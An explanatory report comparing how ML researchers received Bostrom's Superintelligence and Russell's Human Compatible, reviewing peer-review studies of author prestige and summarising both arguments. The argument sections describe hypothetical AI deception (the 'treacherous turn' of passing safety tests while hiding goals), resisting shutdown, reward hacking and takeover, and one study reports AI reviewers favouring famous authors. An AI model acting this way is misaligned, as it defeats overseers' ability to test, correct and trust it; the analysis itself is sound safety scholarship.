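# Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom as messengers of AI risk to machine learning researchers

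## The two authors, their books and their audience

In 2014 the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book about what could happen if people built machines far more capable than themselves. Five years later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which warns of much the same danger. Russell had already co-written the textbook from which much of the artificial intelligence (AI) field learned the subject. Comparing the two men is a natural, though imperfect, way to study how machine learning researchers respond to warnings about their own work from outside and inside the field.

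Concern about AI risk predates both men's work. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) quotes that lecture and adds that the AI literature seldom asks what would happen if the field reached its goal.

In this comparison, a machine learning (ML) researcher is someone who publishes research on systems that learn from data. Ethicists, economists and journalists also reviewed both books, but their reviews are not evidence of what ML researchers thought.

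A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. In *If We Succeed*, Russell mostly writes about general-purpose AI instead, meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans perform well. Such a system would not have to far exceed human ability, though Russell thinks it almost certainly would in many areas, given the speed and memory of computers. He also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines climb until they pass humans.

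Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Russell treats "alignment problem" and "control problem" as two names for the same thing in Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. In Watson's 2026 interview *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années»*, Bostrom calls alignment one of the main challenges and distinguishes it from stopping people from using AI to harm each other. Both books are mainly about alignment.

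The last term, existential risk, is Bostrom's own, and the World Science Festival credits him with pioneering the concept. Newspapers usually take it to mean human extinction, as does Infobae's *Nick Bostrom, filósofo sueco* (2026). Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers outcomes in which intelligent life survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still take existential risk in this wider sense seriously.

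### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom, who is 53, received his doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000, according to Infobae. His *Media resources and contact information* page lists a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and AI as well as philosophy. So he had studied AI, but his reputation did not come from contributing to it. The page lists three earlier books, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and *Human Enhancement* (2009). He founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024, and directed it from 2005. He also held an Oxford professorship from 2008 to 2024.

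Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Infobae reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates all cited it as the main reason for their public warnings about AI. This oversimplifies Hawking's case, because he had coauthored such a warning with Stuart Russell and others in April 2014, about three months before the book came out.

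Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and now directs research there. In a recent paper, he calculates that building superintelligence could increase the life expectancy of people alive today even if it carried a very high risk of killing them (Exame, *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?*, 2026).

### Stuart Russell and the textbook

Russell, born in 1962, studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he has remained. He has published several hundred papers on subjects including probabilistic reasoning, planning, computer vision and machine learning. Some of them concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for AI researchers under 35. His doctoral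 students include Eric Xing, later a prominent ML researcher, and Nando de Freitas worked with Russell as a postdoctoral researcher. This record makes him an insider, meaning an author whom ML researchers recognise as a contributor to AI research.

Stuart Russell directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a second centre on ethics and science, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell* profile. He argues, most recently in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that developers should have to demonstrate certain safety properties before releasing a system.

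Russell's standing outside research circles, and to a large extent inside them, rests on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig and which first appeared in 1995. According to the author's note in *Human Compatible*, over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it. Pearson, its publisher, later gave a figure of more than 1,500 universities for the fourth edition, and the Bennett School adds that they are in 135 countries. These numbers appear to come from the authors and the publisher, and they count institutions rather than readers, so they don't show how many ML researchers learned from the book. Its prominence is in little doubt, though. AI4K12, an initiative that promotes AI teaching in schools, calls the third edition the standard textbook for undergraduate AI courses. Many ML researchers probably knew Russell's name from a reading list years before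 they came across his warnings about AI.

ML researchers may not see Russell simply as one of themselves. AI is a wider field than machine learning, and his textbook with Norvig, *Artificial intelligence*, gives a great deal of space to search, logic and planning. For the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig brought in specialist contributors. The library record lists Ian Goodfellow and Jacob Devlin among them, both well known for work on neural networks.

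Russell has also been openly sceptical of deep learning, the neural-network approach that has dominated ML research since the early 2010s. In *If We Succeed* he predicted that the coming decade would bring a swing back toward systems built on logic and probability theory, with deep learning in a supporting though crucial role, and conceded that this view was far from universal. Early in 2026 he told the Hindustan Times that he had "never really bought into" the argument that more data and computing power would produce human-level intelligence. A researcher who trains large neural networks might admire the textbook and still see Russell as belonging to a neighbouring tradition. He is less of an insider to the people who build the largest current systems than one would infer from the adoption figures.

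The textbook also taught generations of students to think of an intelligent machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, an idea Russell later attacked. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, the science desk of Estonia's public broadcaster, the interviewer asked whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the book's foundations by, say, 2010, and Russell answered, "Or even in 1994."

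### From 2009 to 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook comes out |
| November 2013 | Russell tries out his concerns in public for the first time, in a London talk |
| 19 April 2014 | The *Huffington Post* carries a warning by Russell, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears, with Russell's endorsement |
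| Later in 2014 | Russell publishes a short essay of his own on the danger |
| August 2016 | Berkeley launches the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell |
| 8 October 2019 | Viking publishes *Human Compatible* |
| 28 April 2020 | Pearson publishes the fourth edition of the textbook |

Russell had raised the subject much earlier, in the first edition of the textbook. As he recalls in *Human Compatible*, its closing section, "What If We Do Succeed?", pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. By the third edition (2010 according to Russell, 11 December 2009 according to the entry on *Artificial Intelligence*), many people had begun to think that superhuman AI might not be a good thing. They were, he writes, "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". Bostrom was one of those outsiders. By 2013 Russell had concluded that the question they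 were raising was possibly the most important one facing humanity, and that it belonged in the mainstream of his field.

Russell first made the argument publicly in November 2013, in a non-technical talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. His audience was mostly retired people without scientific training. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, from an asteroid strike to a visit by aliens, and picked the invention of superintelligent AI. He told them that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. The *Huffington Post* article of the following April, nominally a review of the film *Transcendence*, reused that sentence. Russell writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species. He therefore began with a plain-language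 claim about as large as any of Bostrom's, and the mathematics came later.

Russell had gone public with his concern before *Superintelligence* appeared, so he did not get it from reading the finished book. The two men were still far from independent. Russell endorsed the book, calling Bostrom's case persuasive and the future impact of AI perhaps the most important issue people had ever faced. By the summer of 2014 he was also on the advisory boards of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose name includes Bostrom's term "existential risk". Later that year he published the essay that survey designers went on to show to ML researchers.

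Russell's endorsement of Bostrom's book and the five years between the two books complicate any comparison of how they were received. A researcher who picked up *Superintelligence* in 2014 may have seen a recommendation from the coauthor of her old textbook, in which case Russell's reputation had already helped Bostrom. By the time *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, researchers had seen five years of public argument about superintelligence. That could have made Russell's task easier, because the idea was no longer strange, or harder, because they had already made up their minds. Russell addressed that argument in a chapter called "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", which is about the dispute over whether the risk is real.

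By 2019 Russell also had the support of other established researchers. When the Berkeley centre opened in 2016, its co-principal investigators included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who work on robotics and machine learning at Berkeley, and Michael Wellman and Joseph Halpern, who work on multi-agent systems and on reasoning about knowledge. Readers could see from this list that serious AI researchers cared about the problem.

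Meanwhile the field had changed. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, in 2016 and the reigning champion, Ke Jie, in 2017. Russell notes that some experts had not expected such a result before 2097, if ever. In 2019 he estimated that investors and governments had put more money into AI in the previous five years than in all the field's earlier history. His own AI course had grown from 25 students in 1990 to more than 900. Given this growth, many of the ML researchers who could have read *Human Compatible* when it was published had probably not been in the field when *Superintelligence* came out, so any comparison of how the two books were received must also account for the change in audience.

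### Russell's aim and the question

In the preface to *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that the book was for a general audience but that he hoped it would be "of value in convincing specialists in artificial intelligence to rethink their fundamental assumptions". This is a demanding standard for judging the book, because specialists could praise it, or agree that advanced AI might be dangerous, without rethinking those assumptions. By this measure, the book would have failed with a specialist who shared Russell's fears but went on building systems in the usual way. "Specialists in artificial intelligence" is also a broader group than ML researchers, so some of those he might convince would fall outside the audience this report considers.

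Some of Russell's sympathisers expected the book to persuade people largely because he wrote it. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review by someone who had spent two summers at the Berkeley centre, quotes the same sentence from the preface and calls the book "a key tool for outreach". The reviewer remembers hearing a professional dismiss the whole subject with a lazy personal attack, and closes by asking how much alignment research stands to gain from the advocacy of one of the most distinguished AI researchers ever. The review expresses a friendly reader's hope, which needs testing, that ML researchers would accept from Russell what they had dismissed from others.

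If machine learning researchers did receive *Human Compatible* better than *Superintelligence*, Russell's authorship is one possible reason. Another is the style, since Russell could put the problem in the field's own terms of objectives and uncertainty, although he wrote a trade book and moved most of the technical material into four appendices. He may also have claimed less. He says that success in AI is not certain and is quite unlikely within a few years, but the book's stated purpose is to explain why superintelligence might be the last event in human history. The date may also have mattered, because *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, after AlphaGo and after Bostrom's book. The two books differ in author, style and date, and perhaps in the strength of their claims, so it is hard to tell which of these made the difference, if there was one.

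## How to tell a messenger effect from a framing effect

Finding out which difference between the two books mattered would mean changing them one at a time. There are at least five to consider.

The messenger effect is the difference an author's name makes to how readers receive an argument when the text stays the same. An editor could measure it by printing the same two pages about runaway AI under Russell's name in half the copies and Bostrom's in the other half. Technical framing means putting an argument in the field's own terms, such as objectives, decision processes and theorems, while keeping its conclusion. To measure the effect of framing, one author could write the same warning twice, once as a parable and once as a decision problem with a stated objective.

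Claim strength is how much an argument asserts. "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" is weaker than "advanced AI will probably cause one within twenty years", and a sceptic might accept the first and reject the second, no matter who wrote them. Timing covers what readers already know when they read an argument. The same essay might have looked like science fiction in 2014 and like a reasonable worry in 2019, after AlphaGo.

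Access, the fifth factor, is easy to confuse with the messenger effect because both come with being an insider. An insider has lecture halls, doctoral students and sometimes a textbook. If a professor assigns her own chapter on AI risk to 900 students, they will read it because it is on the syllabus, and they would read an anonymous chapter for the same reason. Access mostly changes who reads or teaches an argument, while the messenger effect can also change what readers think of it. Reading an argument, agreeing with it, calling it important, working on it and teaching it are separate measures of reception, so a factor could change one without changing the others.

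### The two-by-two table

If we set aside claim strength, timing and access for now, there are four combinations, because the author is an insider or an outsider and the text is technical or philosophical. The ratings below are invented averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Technical text | Philosophical text |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | *Human Compatible*: 5.5 | no book |
| **Outsider** | no book | *Superintelligence*: 3.5 |

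The two books differ in both author and style, so they fill only opposite corners of the two-by-two table. We can't tell from them how much of the 2-point gap comes from the author and how much from the style.

Ratings of a technical text by an outsider making the same argument would help separate the two effects. Suppose ML researchers gave this text 5.0. It differs from the outsider's philosophical text, rated 3.5, only in style, so framing explains 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5 points and the messenger explains the remaining 0.5. If they gave it only 4.0 and the books' own ratings stayed the same, framing would explain 0.5 points and the messenger 1.5.

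This arithmetic assumes that the effects add, meaning that technical framing is worth as much to an insider as to an outsider. With m for the messenger effect on a philosophical text, f for the framing effect for an outsider and i for whatever extra comes from combining the two, the gap is

2 = m + f + i,

and the calculation above sets i to zero. That might well be wrong. Suppose the outsider's technical text scores 5.0 and an insider's philosophical text also scores 5.0. Then m and f are both 1.5 and i is −1, so either a trusted name or a technical style does most of the work and having both adds little. Or suppose that both missing texts score 3.5. Then m and f are zero and i is 2, because researchers warm to the argument only when someone they recognise puts it in their own terms. Anyone unwilling to assume that the effects add needs ratings for both missing cells.

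The labels in the grid of author and style are also rough, since *Human Compatible* is a trade book. Real authors have written texts that fit the grid's empty cells, and one study has tested AI safety texts on ML researchers, but in both cases the texts differ in more than author and style. The best-controlled evidence on the effect of the messenger alone comes from experiments on other topics.

### Source credibility

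Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on current controversies and varied the source named at the end of each. On an article about whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy. Others saw the same article credited to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party newspaper, which 1% rated trustworthy.

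The main analysis covers the 61 students who were present for all three questionnaires. Opinion moved toward an article's conclusion in 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not, after subtracting cases where opinion moved away. Students learned the facts about equally well from both, averaging 3.36 correct answers out of four with trusted sources and 3.26 with distrusted ones, so they had understood the distrusted articles but declined to believe them. The effect varied a lot by topic. Oppenheimer moved opinion in 36% of cases and *Pravda* in none, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

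Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Adding the later changes to the first ones gives about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it. Later psychologists questioned whether the distrusted articles had really gained influence, but the trusted ones clearly lost some. The influence of a name probably wouldn't fade like this in the AI debate. Hovland and Weiss expected no fading when people associate a communicator and a position so closely that they think of one when they think of the other, and many researchers probably associate Bostrom with superintelligence in this way.

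The study had no version without a source, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s hurt. Likewise, for the two books, a messenger effect of 1.5 points could mean that Russell's name raises ML researchers' ratings, that Bostrom's lowers them, or both.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo later described when the source should matter less. In their elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and able to think about an argument judge it mainly on its merits, while others rely on cues such as the author's expertise. In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, they had students listen to arguments for a compulsory final-year exam. When the exam was to start the following year, and so would affect the students, the quality of the arguments largely decided their attitudes. When the exam was ten years off, their attitudes depended more on whether the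 proposal came from a national commission on higher education or a high-school class.

The model doesn't give a clear prediction for ML researchers. They can follow a technical argument, and a claim that their work endangers humanity concerns them personally, so the author's name should matter less. But many of them would have learned of each book from a headline or a colleague's remark, and few have training in the philosophy or long-range forecasting that both books rely on. Under the model, a trusted source can also influence how people read an ambiguous argument even when they are paying attention.

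### Named and anonymous peer review

Peer review is a better comparison than a student audience, because the readers are specialists who have agreed to study the text. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, which are fields close to machine learning. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not, although 47 papers received only three reviews.

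Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the scores of reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names, then tested whether reviewers who could see them treated some authors better than that quality would predict. They counted an author as famous if the author had published at least 100 papers, including three or more at earlier meetings of the conference. Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A multiplier of 1.63 would raise a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation to about 35%.

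Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers bid to review. Those who saw names bid for an average of 19.9 papers, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and they favored papers from top universities and companies. The bids influenced which papers reviewers were assigned, so the two groups of reviewers were not perfectly matched on each paper.

A more serious statistical problem arises if famous authors really do write better papers and two anonymous reviewers can measure quality only roughly. (At this conference, two anonymous reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of just 0.38.) The estimate will then miss some of the real quality, and the analysis will attribute the missing part to fame. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated unbiased reviewing and found that under plausible conditions this test could report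 a bias half the time or more, when it should do so at most 5% of the time. They did not set out to show that the original finding was false, and it may well be true. But the same problem arises in comparing the two books. If Russell's argument is better than Bostrom's, and our measure of argument quality is crude, part of the improvement will look like a messenger effect.

A study can separate the two effects by keeping the text fixed and changing only the named author, but this is hard to do honestly because it normally means putting a false name on someone's work. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Nobel and novice* by using a finance paper that Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua had written together. Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career colleague at the same institute, had 42. The journal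 could therefore show reviewers either name, or neither, without lying. An equivalent test for AI risk would need a text that an insider and an outsider had written together.

The journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Of those who answered, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. To study judgement separately from willingness to read, Huber and colleagues then looked at the 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an invitation with no name on it. These reviewers saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

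| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Inoua | 65.4% |

The anonymous version provides the baseline that the Yale study lacked. Compared with it, naming Smith, the prominent author, lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and naming Inoua, who was unknown, raised it by about 17. Inoua's disadvantage may be smaller in practice, because reviewers who accepted an invitation that named him were more lenient than those who had accepted an anonymous one. Among the reviewers whose invitation named him, the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant.

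These are very large effects for a name, and most other studies have found smaller ones. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university. They found weak evidence of bias, perhaps partly because a university's name is a much fainter signal than a Nobel laureate's.

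*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, reports no serious doubt that seeing an author's identity changes how reviewers behave. The direction of the change is less settled. In one of the largest trials, which the economist Rebecca Blank ran at the *American Economic Review* and published in 1991, the journal accepted 14.1% of papers when referees saw the authors' names and 10.6% when it hid them. Authors from the five top-ranked departments did about equally well either way. The largest differences were among authors from the departments just below them, from foreign institutions and from American institutions outside academia. When the journal hid the author's name, referees still guessed it correctly in about 46% of cases. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 overview, likewise describes reviewers' biases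 as highly sensitive to context.

The most recent evidence comes from ML itself. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 18,000 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main meetings. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors first post their papers online, where reviewers can look them up. Zhao and colleagues treated papers posted before review began as open, and papers posted only after the decisions, or never, as blind.

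Ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions in both groups, as expected if researchers at higher-ranked institutions write somewhat better papers. They rose slightly more in the open group. The extra rise from the lowest to the highest institutional standing was 0.06 to 0.19 points on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, depending on whether the analysis used the first author, the most reputable author or the average of all authors. It was statistically significant for the last two. Most of the difference was in borderline papers, where a small change in rating can decide acceptance. Zhao and colleagues call the difference an upper bound on the effect of reputation because authors who post early tend to come from higher-ranked institutions.

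They also ran a version that held the manuscript fixed and used five AI models as reviewers. Four of the five rated the manuscript 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the prompt described the author as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than a less established one. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports average gaps of both 0.32 and 0.18 points for what appears to be the same setting. The result is evidence about AI models, and I would be cautious about applying it to ML researchers.

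None of these experiments varies whether the author belongs to the reviewers' field, which is the difference that matters most for the two books. Smith and Inoua are both economists, and the conference studies compare more and less prominent members of the same field. Bostrom was prominent too, but in another discipline. The experiments make it plausible that Russell's standing helped him, but they don't measure how much ML researchers discount a philosopher. Boudreau also points out that an author's seniority, institution, field and networks go together, so an experiment that reveals a name can seldom show which of them reviewers responded to.

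### Whether deferring to an insider is a mistake

A messenger effect isn't necessarily a bias. Tomkins and colleagues leave open whether a reviewer does anything wrong by using an author's institution to guess which papers will be interesting. A reader who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to know who wrote it, but much of the argument about advanced AI can't be checked that way. Someone who can't check a claim has good reason to ask whether its author is likely to know whether it's true.

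In the Nobel experiment, reviewers who saw Smith's name gave the paper higher marks on all six questions that the journal asked, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate. The higher marks for figures and tables are harder to defend, because reviewers could see these for themselves. An author's record is reasonable evidence about work that a reviewer can't see, such as how carefully the author handled the data, but it should add little to a judgement about a visible chart.

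How much an insider knows depends on the question. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Russell has contributory expertise in AI. Bostrom might claim interactional expertise in AI, since he studied the subject and has long argued with its practitioners, and on existential risk he is the one with contributory expertise. An ML researcher who dismissed him only because he had never built a system would be overlooking interactional expertise.

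The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. The term applies to Russell as well as Bostrom, since Russell trespasses when he moves from how machines optimise objectives to what people value or how governments will behave. Whether advanced AI threatens humanity is a question about algorithms, human values, economics and politics, and Ballantyne recognises that such questions make trespassing hard to avoid.

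Another reason to listen to an insider is that he may be speaking against his own interest. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 4. An outsider who studies catastrophes for a living might issue a warning with probability 60% if the danger is real and 40% if it isn't. His warning multiplies the odds by 60/40 = 1.5, which raises the reader's estimate to about 27%. An insider with a career invested in AI might warn with probability 30% if the danger is real and only 5% if it isn't. His warning multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the estimate to 60%. The insider is less likely to warn in either case, but his warning counts for more because he would rarely give a false one.

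The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of a false warning. Russell was already well established when he spoke out, so he may have risked little personally, and by 2019 he had a research centre devoted to the problem. If the chance of a false warning were 15%, the multiplier would fall to 2 and the reader's estimate would rise only to 33%.

Selection is a bigger problem. Imagine 100 equally eminent insiders, each with an independent 5% chance of warning about a danger that doesn't exist. The chance that at least one warns is over 99%. A reader who hears about Russell because he spoke up should therefore ask what the others think. Using the same figures, each silent insider multiplies the odds of a real danger by 70/95, or about 0.74, so six silent insiders roughly cancel out one who warns. (Real researchers influence one another, so their warnings and their silence would both count for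 less than this.) If most of Russell's colleagues disagreed with him, deferring to insiders as a group could lead a reader away from his conclusion.

Skill at building AI systems doesn't imply skill at predicting what will become of them. Some experts' forecasts for Go were off by about eighty years. The arrival of general-purpose AI is even harder to predict because it would happen only once, so nobody can improve by practising on earlier cases. An ML researcher could reasonably trust Russell more than Bostrom on what a learning algorithm will do with a badly chosen objective, while trusting neither much on when general-purpose AI will arrive. A reader test could use this difference to tell good reasoning from a halo effect. If Russell's name raised ratings mainly for claims about how algorithms behave, readers would probably be using it as evidence of expertise. An equal rise for his claims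 about dates and politics would be hard to justify.

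## What Bostrom and Russell each argue

Bostrom and Russell both argue that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and that the likely cause is a badly chosen goal rather than malice. They disagree about how quickly this could happen, how much the danger depends on speed, and what AI researchers should do about it.

### Bostrom's argument

The central argument of *Superintelligence* has six premises.

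1. Superintelligent machines are possible.
2. Once a machine reaches roughly human level, it could become superintelligent very quickly.
3. The first machine to do so could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
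6. A machine with harmful goals could behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough to win (the treacherous turn).

Bostrom concludes that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence.

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff starts from an equation in which a machine's intelligence grows at a rate of O/R. O is the skilled effort going into improving the machine, and R is how hard it is to improve. While people do all the work, O grows slowly. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, O rises with its intelligence, and if R stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a slow one is unlikely. But nobody knows how R behaves near human level, so the equation alone can't show how fast a takeoff would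 be. If R rose in proportion to intelligence, it would cancel the rise in O, and intelligence would grow at a constant rate.

Speed matters to Bostrom because a fast rise to superintelligence would remove the chance to learn from mistakes. If ten companies had comparable machines and one machine went wrong, the other nine companies might contain it, and engineers could fix the fault in the next version. A machine that went from human level to superintelligence over a weekend would have no rivals, and its designers might never get to build a next version. Bostrom isn't reassured by futures with several competing powers either, but his argument for catastrophe is most direct when one machine gets far ahead.

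The orthogonality thesis is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what is right. It concerns only what is possible, so to argue that a bad goal is likely, Bostrom adds that simple goals are easier to program than human values, and that a powerful machine may satisfy a goal in a way its designers never intended. A superintelligence with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, recalls that a large part of Bostrom's book explains why adding exceptions to such goals wouldn't work.

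The treacherous turn makes the danger hard to test for. Suppose a machine with good goals and a machine with bad goals would both be certain to pass a safety test, the second because it has worked out that passing is useful. A pass then does not change the odds that a machine has good goals. Researchers who settle disputes by experiment have reason to find this premise frustrating, since on Bostrom's account years of good behaviour would be weak evidence against his argument.

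### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible*, Russell starts from how AI researchers already work. His argument has five premises.

1. Machines more capable than people are possible, though nobody can predict when they will arrive.
2. Researchers build machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people (the standard model).
3. Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can't write down their objectives completely and correctly (the King Midas problem).
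4. A capable machine with a fixed objective will resist attempts to switch it off and will acquire resources, because both help it to achieve the objective.
5. A species that gives rise to something more capable than itself may lose control of its own future (the gorilla problem).

Russell concludes that people will lose control of increasingly capable machines if researchers keep to the standard model, and that the field should therefore abandon it.

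The standard model covers most of the field. Russell's examples in *If We Succeed* are a route planner that finds the least-cost path and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. He adds that economists, statisticians and control engineers work the same way. An ML researcher reading the second premise would recognise her own loss function, the quantity she trains a system to minimise.

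King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved. The worry that a machine could likewise do what we ask instead of what we want is much older than either book. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in 1960. Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrates it with a vacuum-cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Bostrom's example of an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces shows the same failure. The textbook's example involves only a dirty floor and the sort of reward function students write for homework.

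The gorilla problem is about power. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. The comparison shows that being less capable is dangerous, but it takes the King Midas problem to explain why machines that people designed would act against them.

Russell then proposes three principles for building machines differently, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes choices, commands, requests and even inaction.

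### Where the arguments overlap

| Claim | Bostrom | Russell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could far exceed people | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Greater intelligence doesn't bring better goals | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Machines with very different goals will resist shutdown and gather resources | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| People will specify goals badly | One of several difficulties | Central | Shared, with more weight |
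| The takeoff could be very fast | Central | A possible worst case | Weakened |
| A machine may hide its intentions until it is strong | Central | Mentioned in passing | Weakened |
| One machine could come to dominate the world | Central | Not needed | Dropped |
| The field's own definition of AI is a mistake | No | Central | Added |
| A machine uncertain of its goal will accept correction | One idea among many | The main remedy | Developed |

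The idea in the last row was not Russell's alone. In his chapter on how a machine might acquire values, Bostrom imagines sealing a description of the right values in an envelope and telling a machine to maximise whatever the description contains. The machine can't see inside, so it has to estimate the contents from evidence. This is close to Russell's second and third principles. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues turned an idea of this kind into a mathematical model and proved results about it.

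Russell also narrows the subject. Bostrom discusses several routes to superintelligence, including whole-brain emulation, or copying a human brain into a computer. Russell dismisses emulation in one sentence as obviously a bad idea. This annoyed the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about emulations and reviewed Russell's book in *Russell's Human Compatible*.

### Whether Russell claims less

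Alexander thinks Russell is defending "a much weaker proposition than the ones Bostrom focuses on". In his reading, Russell argues only that AI systems will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that "maybe we should worry about this". This argument doesn't assume a super-fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots. Neither Alexander nor Hanson is an ML researcher, so this report uses their reviews only as interpretations of the book.

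Alexander treats an argument that assumes less as if it also concluded less. Reaching an alarming conclusion from fewer premises makes an argument more robust, but it doesn't make the conclusion milder. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a fast takeoff that leaves one machine in charge can't consistently think Bostrom's main scenario is more than 10% likely, however convincing she finds the rest of his book. Her doubts about takeoff don't limit Russell's argument in this way, and she might consistently think it 50% likely to be right.

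Alexander is correct about assumptions. He notes that "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power that controls the world, is not in Russell's index. Russell discusses a fast takeoff, but only as a possibility. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Russell writes that if it came before anyone had solved the control problem, "the game would be over". Elsewhere he expects some time to prepare, because several major breakthroughs are still needed.

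Russell also expects superintelligent AI later than many of his colleagues do. He guessed it would take about eighty years, which he called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. Bostrom didn't favor early dates either, and thought the experts in the surveys he reported gave too little weight to late ones. They differ less on timing than the reputations of their books would suggest.

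Russell, however, makes a stronger claim than Bostrom about how likely disaster is if researchers carry on as usual. Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default outcome and warned in his preface that many of the points in his book were probably wrong. Russell wrote without hedging in *Human Compatible* that as machines of the standard kind become more intelligent, they "will resist attempts to switch them off". In 2022 he went further and wrote that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable", although this claim is conditional on the field not changing course.

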